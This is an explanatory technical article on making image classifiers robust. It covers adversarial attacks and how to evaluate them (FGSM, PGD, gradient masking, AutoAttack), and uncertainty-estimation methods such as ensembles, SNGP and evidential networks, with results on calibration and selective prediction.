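# Making neural networks robust through training and architecture: uncertainty modelling, smoothness regularisation and adversarial retraining

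## What robustness means and how it is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to examples. Neural networks recognise images, control vehicles and answer questions, and they often do very well on test data that resemble their training examples. But small changes to an image, such as sensor noise, fog or a pattern too faint for a person to notice, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even though the image still plainly shows the same thing. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the correct answer despite such changes to the input.

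Most of the research uses image classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a score $z_i$ for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. In CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ has 3,072 entries and the network computes ten scores. The formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns the scores into probabilities. A loss function measures how bad the answer is, and is usually the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9, and rises to 2.3 when that probability falls to 0.1.

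Training lowers the loss by following its gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Finding it takes little computation, and most attacks start from it.

### Four kinds of change

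An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that the network makes a mistake. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the attacker's options as all valid inputs $z$ whose distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation, which is the difference between the two inputs. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

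A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every value by up to eight steps. The norm matters as much as the number. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.74, an attacker could instead turn one pixel from black to white and leave the rest alone, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

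Common corruptions are changes that are not meant to cause harm. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, lists sensor noise, degraded data transfer and weather changes among the disturbances a developer should expect. The equivalents in text are typing errors and substituted words.

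Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a network receives in use differ, as a whole, from those in its training set. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine. The new images all look different from the ones the network learned from, even though no single image is faulty.

Robustness can also be tested against changes of scene, such as a rotated camera, a displaced object or different lighting. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its subject obvious to a person but changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a range of angles describes the change better than a small norm budget. These tests can also mislead. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a network trained on images rotated by 90° can overfit to exactly that rotation and gain nothing at 45°.

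The boundaries between these kinds are loose. Snow on one photograph is a corruption, but snow throughout a set of winter photographs is a distribution shift for a network trained on summer ones, and a rotation becomes adversarial when an attacker searches for the most damaging angle. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, therefore split any claim of robustness into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which perturbations; a robustness figure means little without both answers.

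### Why the worst case differs from the average

A network can tolerate random noise very well and still fail against a deliberate perturbation of the same size. A linear score is enough to show why. Let

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i,$$

where every weight $w_i$ is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and let each input value move by at most $\epsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$.

An attacker who wants to raise the score adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total shift is $0.031 \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$. Random noise that adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ with equal probability mostly cancels out. Its average effect is zero and its typical effect (one standard deviation) is $0.031 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$,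 or about 55. If the score lies 0.5 from the threshold between two classes, the attacker can cross it, whereas noise would need a fluctuation of almost 29 standard deviations.

The gap widens as inputs grow. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of equal size, this ratio is about 388. Tests with random noise would not reveal the problem, however many were run.

This is the argument that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put forward to explain why adversarial examples exist at all. They then carried it over to neural networks by putting the gradient where the weights had been. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

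$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

FGSM needs only one gradient computation and one step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, it made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. They also ran a control relevant to the arithmetic above, training the same kind of network on images with added random noise of size $\epsilon$ in the hope of making it robust to perturbations. This barely helped. The error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% when the noise was $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random for each pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

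The linear example shows that the worst case and the average can differ by a large factor, and FGSM works in practice, but the example does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the linear argument assumes that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they lay on different pieces, with more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

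### Stronger attacks and gradient masking

FGSM takes one large step along a slope measured at the starting point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

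where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back to the allowed set. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the projection simply clips each value that has moved too far. The attacker usually begins at a random point within the budget and may repeat the run from several such points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points around individual test images. The runs ended in places far apart from one another, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

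That conjecture assumes that the gradient is informative, which it may not be. In gradient masking, gradients vanish or are misleading. Gradient attacks then fail even though adversarial examples exist, and in a table of results this looks the same as robustness.

The simplest case involves no trickery. Multiply all the scores of a classifier by 1,000. The highest score is still the highest, so every answer stays the same, and so does every adversarial example. But the probability of the chosen class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss,

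$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

becomes zero, and PGD has nowhere to go. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in this condition. Almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero. When they divided its scores by a constant, which changes no decision, the same PGD attack gave a far more accurate picture of its weakness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on masked gradients. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. Four of the seven methods had 0% accuracy under attack when tested on their own.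 The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

They traced the masking to three causes and found a way round each. Some defences pass the image through a step that has no usable derivative, such as a filter meant to clean it. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker runs the filter as normal but treats it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. Other defences add randomness at test time, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The rest run a long optimisation loop on the input, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or explode, so the attacker uses a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

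Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which only queries the network, does better than a white-box attack with access to its weights.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
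- A larger budget does not bring more success.

Each of these signs would be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient attack were working properly. But a defence can show none of the five and still score well because its gradients mislead the attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking do not fit it.

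A defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of how the defence works and targets its weakest part. Athalye and colleagues point out that the defender has the harder task of showing that no attack succeeds, since one successful attack refutes a defence. The problem has persisted since 2018, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises two findings from 2025. The first is that diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations from the input, lost its apparent robustness once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of its randomness. The second is that TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings.

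### AutoAttack, robust accuracy and certified accuracy

The quality of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of whoever designs it. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run in the same way on any defence. Their test, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The step begins at twice the budget, and at set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving the search resumes from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein built to be immune to the rescaling problem:

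$$\frac{r - z_y}{a - c}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, $r$ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $a$ and $c$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss does not change. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

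Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Stronger attacks exist, and Talluri cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, allows for this by giving both the AutoAttack result and the best known figure for each model, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

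Papers on robustness often report three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the classification. Some methods prove this only up to a small probability of error.

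Robust accuracy, measured by attacking a network, is an upper bound on its true accuracy under worst-case perturbations, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack changes its answer on 30 of those, and a proof guarantees its answer on 45. Robust accuracy is then 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. The other 15 images withstood the attack but are not covered by the proof. A better attack could lower the first figure, and a better proof could raise the second. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of work, recommends using strong adaptive attacks and reporting clean and robust accuracy under equal budgets. A gain in robust accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how much accuracy was lost on ordinary images.

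### Where countermeasures can act

One more quantity describes how sharply a network responds to its input. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a score $f$ is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs:

$$K = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

$K$ depends on the norm, as the budget does. For the linear score above and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $K$ is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72, and $K$ times 8/255 is 0.96, the same as the attacker's shift above. If a score is further than $K\epsilon$ from the threshold, no perturbation within the budget can move it across. A small $K$ doesn't by itself make a classifier good, because a score that never changes has $K = 0$ but can't distinguish between classes.

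The countermeasures built into networks or their training fall into three families. Some architectures estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs, so that the system can withhold an answer or refer the case to a person when uncertainty is high. Smoothness penalties and constraints flatten the function the network computes, so that a small change in the input cannot change the scores much. Adversarial training and retraining correct known errors by feeding inputs that fooled the network back into training with the right labels. In the standard form, training minimises the same loss that an attacker maximises.

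Assessors have begun to ask about such measures. Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to document how training makes a network more robust, giving adversarial training and regularisation as examples, and cover uncertainty estimation in a separate chapter. The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists adversarial examples separately, under cybersecurity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act sets no metric or threshold, as Tamponi and colleagues complain, so for now providers have to choose the perturbations and budgets and defend their choice.

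## Networks that estimate their own uncertainty

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, tested a standard digit classifier on an image of a handwritten 1 rotated by increasing angles. The network classified the image correctly at small angles, but as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. It assigned quite a high probability to the wrong digit in both ranges, so nothing in the output would have alerted a user to the error.

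Uncertainty estimation is meant to supply that alert, and it can bring two benefits, either of which can occur without the other. Several of the methods average many predictions, which cancels some errors and makes the answer more accurate. All of them also give each answer a number that should be higher when the answer is likely to be wrong.

A classifier's ordinary probabilities are a poor warning that an input is unfamiliar. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) trace this to the last layer, whose scores depend on where the input lies relative to the boundaries between classes, but not on its distance from the training examples. An image unlike anything in the training set can lie far from every boundary, and the network then gives one class a probability close to 1.

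Researchers divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and training on more images will not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The rotated 1 is an example, since a network trained on rotated digits would have little trouble with it.

### Averaging over many sets of weights

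Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data about as well. They tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and can disagree elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network makes use of this. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights chosen before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give a posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, in which weights that fit the data well are more probable. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

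$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so most practical methods draw a limited number of weight sets, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_S$, and average their predictions. The methods differ in how they obtain these sets.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the training loss plus a term for the prior. Each round gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point under a rule that makes the accepted positions follow the posterior in the long run. The method stores a collection of weight sets and runs the network with all of them to make a prediction. In its exact form, every small step needs a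 gradient over the whole training set. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the method as more faithful to the posterior than the alternatives, but very computationally demanding and hard to scale. It serves mainly as a reference, and the survey cites a 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues which found that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from it.

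Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and width of every curve to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\right].$$

The first term is the average loss on the training data when the weights come from $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and keeps the curves close to the prior. To make a prediction, the system draws weights from the curves $S$ times and averages the outputs. The network has twice as many parameters because each weight needs two numbers.

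Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training method. Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's internal units to zero at each training step, which discourages units from relying too heavily on one another. Developers normally switch it off for prediction. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network $S$ times on the same input with different units dropped each time, and averaging the outputs. They showed that this amounts to variational inference with an unusual choice of $q$. One drawback is that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training is regularised and how large the reported uncertainty is.

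Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, are simpler still. A developer trains $M$ networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predicted probabilities.

The table gives costs in multiples of one ordinary network.

| Method | Training | Passes per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | very high | $S$ | $S$ |
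| Variational inference | about 2 | $S$ | 2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $S$ | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 128 passes for dropout and variational inference on CIFAR-10, and ensembles of ten networks. Most of the gain came from the first five passes or networks. In practice, ensembles usually have five networks.

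Deep ensembles are the least clearly Bayesian of these methods, but they usually perform best. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Fort and colleagues' explanation that the loss of a large network has many separate valleys with high ridges between them. Variational inference and dropout explore around a single valley, so their samples resemble one another. Networks that start from different random weights end in different valleys and make different mistakes. Attempts to get the same effect with fewer computing resources tend to lose this variety. In each layer of BatchEnsemble, for example, all members share one weight matrix and each has only two small vectors of its own. Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that the members compute nearly the same function.

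Liu and colleagues point out that even a full ensemble is overconfident far from the training data if every member is. Some of the published advantage of ensembles over single networks also comes from leaving the single networks' probabilities uncorrected. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the advantage shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right.

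### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A set of predictions contains more information than its average, because it also shows how far the members disagree. The usual way to extract this starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. For $M$ predictions $p_1$ to $p_M$ with average $\bar{p}$, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

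$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}\right].$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric, because it is the doubt that remains inside each member. The average divergence of the members from their mean counts as epistemic, because it comes from disagreement between models that all fit the training data. (It is also the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, the name it has in most papers.)

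Suppose two networks classify the same input into one of two classes. If one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own output has an entropy of $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325$, so the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.368. If both networks instead output (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.693, but all of it is aleatoric. A user who sees only the averaged probabilities cannot tell these cases apart, although more training data might well resolve the disagreement in the first case and would probably not help in the second.

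Wimmer and colleagues, whose criticism Gillis and Trappenberg report, showed that splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts can understate the epistemic part when ensemble members disagree without being confident. Two networks that output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) choose opposite classes, yet the aleatoric part is 0.673 and the epistemic part only 0.020. Schweighofer and colleagues proposed measuring the divergence between every pair of members instead of the divergence from the mean. This measure responds more strongly to disagreement, but it has no upper limit, and one member that gives a class a probability near zero can dominate the result. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the division is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric for one choice of model and input features and as epistemic for another.

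The approach must change for language models, because there is no fixed list of classes and many sentences express the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to one question, group two answers together if each implies the other, and compute the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers have one meaning and three have another, this semantic entropy is 0.611, regardless of wording. It measures total uncertainty, and a high value can indicate that the model has made up an answer.

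### Uncertainty from a single pass

Averaging multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, which is a serious obstacle for phones and real-time systems. Other designs estimate uncertainty from a single run of one network.

Liu and colleagues approach the problem by asking what a classifier should output when it has no information about an input. They treat this as a game in which the true labels of unfamiliar inputs may be as unfavourable as possible. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that an input comes from the same domain as the training data, and there are $K$ classes, the best strategy is

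$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \pi(x))\, \frac{1}{K}.$$

The classifier should keep its learned prediction on familiar inputs and spread its probability evenly across the classes on unfamiliar ones. This rule is conservative, because a pickup truck may be new to a network trained on other trucks, yet "truck" is still a sensible answer. But any approximation to this rule needs some measure of how far an input lies from the training data. SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, was designed to provide one.

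One of SNGP's two changes to the network is to make the output layer an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to known examples. The similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert^2 / 2)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the hidden layers compute from $x$. The similarity is 0.61 when the distance between $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ is 1, and 0.01 when the distance is 3. An input with almost no similarity to any training example gets a score near zero and a variance near its maximum.

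An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with one row and one column for every training example. SNGP avoids this with a fixed layer of random cosine functions, $\phi(x)$, followed by trainable output weights $\beta$. Training proceeds as usual. During the last pass over the data the system also builds up a matrix that records which directions in the space of $\phi$ the training examples cover. For two classes it is

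$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i (1 - p_i)\, \phi(x_i)\, \phi(x_i)^{\top},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$ and $\tau$ is a constant from the prior. At prediction the network computes a score $m = \phi(x)^{\top}\beta$ and a variance $v = \phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)$, and then shrinks the score to $m / \sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}$ (here $\pi$ is the ordinary 3.14). With two classes, a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when the variance is zero and 0.73 when it is 20.

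All this is useful only if distance in the hidden layers reflects distance between the inputs, and in an ordinary network it may not. Training can map very different images to almost the same point, a fault known as feature collapse. The other change that SNGP makes is meant to keep the hidden layers within the bounds

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x').$$

The lower bound prevents collapse. The upper bound is a Lipschitz constant of the kind described earlier, and it stops a meaningless change in the pixels from moving the representation far. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ below 1, one block multiplies the distance between two points by a factor between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 + \alpha$. SNGP limits $\alpha$ by spectral normalisation, which caps how much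 each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or multiply it by 58. Liu and colleagues aim to preserve distances only approximately. Most networks reduce the number of dimensions along the way, so they cannot preserve every distance, and a very tight cap would push every block towards leaving its input unchanged. Developers tune the cap on validation data.

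Evidential networks take a different route and output the uncertainty directly. Sensoy and colleagues replace the final softmax with a function that cannot go below zero, and they interpret its $K$ outputs as amounts of evidence $e_k$ for each class. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

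Here $S$ is the total of the parameters, $\hat{p}_k$ is the average probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty, also called vacuity. Suppose the evidence for three classes is (8, 1, 0). The parameters are (9, 2, 1), their total is 12, the average probabilities are (0.75, 0.17, 0.08), and the vacuity is 3/12, or 0.25. Evidence of (89, 19, 9) gives the same probabilities but a vacuity of 0.025. With no evidence, every class gets a probability of 1/3 and the vacuity is 1.

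Training minimises the squared error of the average probabilities plus their variance under the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[(y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k (1 - \hat{p}_k)}{S + 1}\right],$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A further penalty, phased in over the first ten passes through the data, pulls the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Prediction costs one pass.

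Evidential training can stall. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, proved that when a network outputs zero evidence for a training example, the gradient of the loss on that example is also zero. The network is meant to output zero evidence for unfamiliar inputs, but if it does so for a difficult training image, it learns nothing from that image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one standard evidential network reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 points below an ordinary classifier. Pandey and colleagues add a term that raises the evidence for the correct class and restores the gradient.

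Prior networks, introduced by Malinin and Gales in 2018, also output a Dirichlet distribution, but developers train them on additional images from outside the task so that they recognise such inputs as foreign. This removes much of the overconfidence that evidential networks can show far from their training data, provided that the additional images resemble the foreign inputs the network later receives. Posterior networks, a later variant, drop the additional images and estimate how densely the training data fill the region around an input.

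A more basic objection to evidential training, which Pandey and colleagues associate with Bengs, Jürgens and others, is that the vacuity may not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. A training label records the class of an image but not how much the network still has to learn, so the loss has no target against which to check the amount of evidence. In the example above, with the first class correct, the squared error is 0.097 and the variance term is 0.031. Multiplying all three parameters by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged and cuts the variance term to 0.003. The network can therefore lower this part of its loss by outputting more evidence for the same image. The penalty on wrong-class evidence counteracts this, and the balance between the two effects depends on settings the developer chose.

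In practice, the ranking of inputs by vacuity may matter more than the vacuity values themselves. A system deciding which cases to refer to a person needs only the order, which would stay the same if every vacuity doubled. Gillis and Trappenberg rate evidential networks above ordinary classifier probabilities at detecting inputs unlike the training data, and close to ensembles when the network was trained with outliers or estimates density. They base this rating mainly on the 2020 paper that introduced posterior networks.

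### Abstaining when uncertain

Selective prediction means answering only when the uncertainty is below a threshold. For example, a classifier that answers on all 100 images in a set might get 80 right. If it instead abstains on the 20 images with the highest uncertainty, and 12 of those would have been errors, it gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, which raises its accuracy on the images it answers from 80% to 90%. Abstaining on 20 images at random would leave accuracy at about 80%. A stricter threshold gives higher accuracy on fewer images.

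In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on selective prediction and on detecting images from other datasets. For selective prediction, they varied the share of rejected images from none to nearly all and averaged the accuracy on the rest. For detection, they computed the probability that a random image from another dataset gets a higher epistemic uncertainty than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

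| Method | Selective prediction, ImageNet | Foreign images, ImageNet | Foreign images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Variational inference | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.767 | 0.884 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.890 |

An unmodified network is hard to beat at selective prediction, where the ensemble is only slightly better. The ensemble's advantage is larger on images unlike the training data. Credal methods, which turn the predictions of several networks into a set of possible distributions instead of one average, did slightly better still on these images, scoring 0.828 on ImageNet and 0.952 on CIFAR-10.

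The evidential network's ranking is far better than chance in every column, so it contains useful information. But it is worse in every column than the ranking an ordinary classifier already provides, which removes most of the practical case for the method, at least on these datasets.

The figures for SNGP conflict with other accounts. Liu and colleagues reported that it outperformed other single-network methods in calibration and in detecting inputs unlike the training data, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as matching a deep ensemble with little more computation than a single pass. Hofman and colleagues found that it did worse than the unmodified network on all three measures. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since the cap on the weight matrices has to suit the architecture, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that related single-pass estimates are sensitive to such choices. It would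 be unwise to rely on SNGP for warnings as good as an ensemble's without testing it on the task in question.

The formula used to compute uncertainty can matter as much as the network. Hofman and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and changed only the formula for epistemic uncertainty. The entropy split scored 0.901 at detecting images from CIFAR-100, while a version based on the probability of the most likely class scored 0.799, below the 0.872 of a single network. Performance on selective prediction, which uses total uncertainty, hardly changed.

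A high score for selective prediction does not by itself show that a network's uncertainty estimates are good, because a network that makes fewer errors has fewer to catch. Active learning, in which the model selects the examples that people should label next, helps to separate the benefit of better uncertainty estimates from that of better predictions. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better than a single network with a good selection rule. But ensembles that selected images at random matched that network, so Hofman and colleagues attributed most of the gain to better predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to show where more data would help, but on one set of tabular data, an ensemble that used it to select examples averaged an accuracy of 0.783 over the rounds, while a single network with random selection averaged 0.875.

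### Corruption and distribution shift

The tests so far used clean images from the training task and images from other datasets. In most robustness problems, however, the image still belongs to a known class but looks different. The study by Ovadia and colleagues has long been the standard reference for this case. They applied 16 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared single networks, ensembles, dropout, variational inference and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by one constant, which the developer chooses so that the probabilities match the accuracy on held-out data.

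The main measure of how well the network's uncertainty warned of errors was calibration error. It groups predictions by the probability the network gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the share that were correct. If a network is 90% sure of each prediction in a group but only 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew. The gaps between methods were largest under heavy corruption. The table shows the upper quartile of the calibration error, the level that a quarter of the corrupted test sets exceeded.

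| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling works well on clean data and under mild corruption, but it uses the same constant for all inputs, so it cannot lower the confidence further when the images get worse. Ensembles were also the most accurate under shift. To test whether size explained this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single and dropout networks. The larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption.

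On ImageNet, dropout improved calibration but not the Brier score, which is the squared error of the whole list of probabilities. Its median calibration error was 0.043, against 0.102 for the single network, so its probabilities were a better guide to its accuracy. Its median Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The ensemble improved both, with a median calibration error of 0.032 and a median Brier score of 0.667.

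The ranking of the methods varied between datasets. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean images but gave the best probabilities when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. It proved hard to train on ImageNet and on text. Even the best method sometimes did poorly. In a task with bacterial DNA sequences, the test data mixed ten known classes with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Of the best method's predictions with a probability of 0.9 or more, fewer than 65% were correct.

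These results are from 2019, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer architectures are often better calibrated without any correction. Hofman and colleagues did not test corrupted images, but a recent medical study did. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (Shet, Liang and Zhang, August 2026) examined networks that mark brain tumours in MRI scans by labelling each voxel (small volume element). The researchers trained three networks on the same data from different random seeds and tested them on 271 scans that none of the three had seen. They trained only three because each took about 29 hours.

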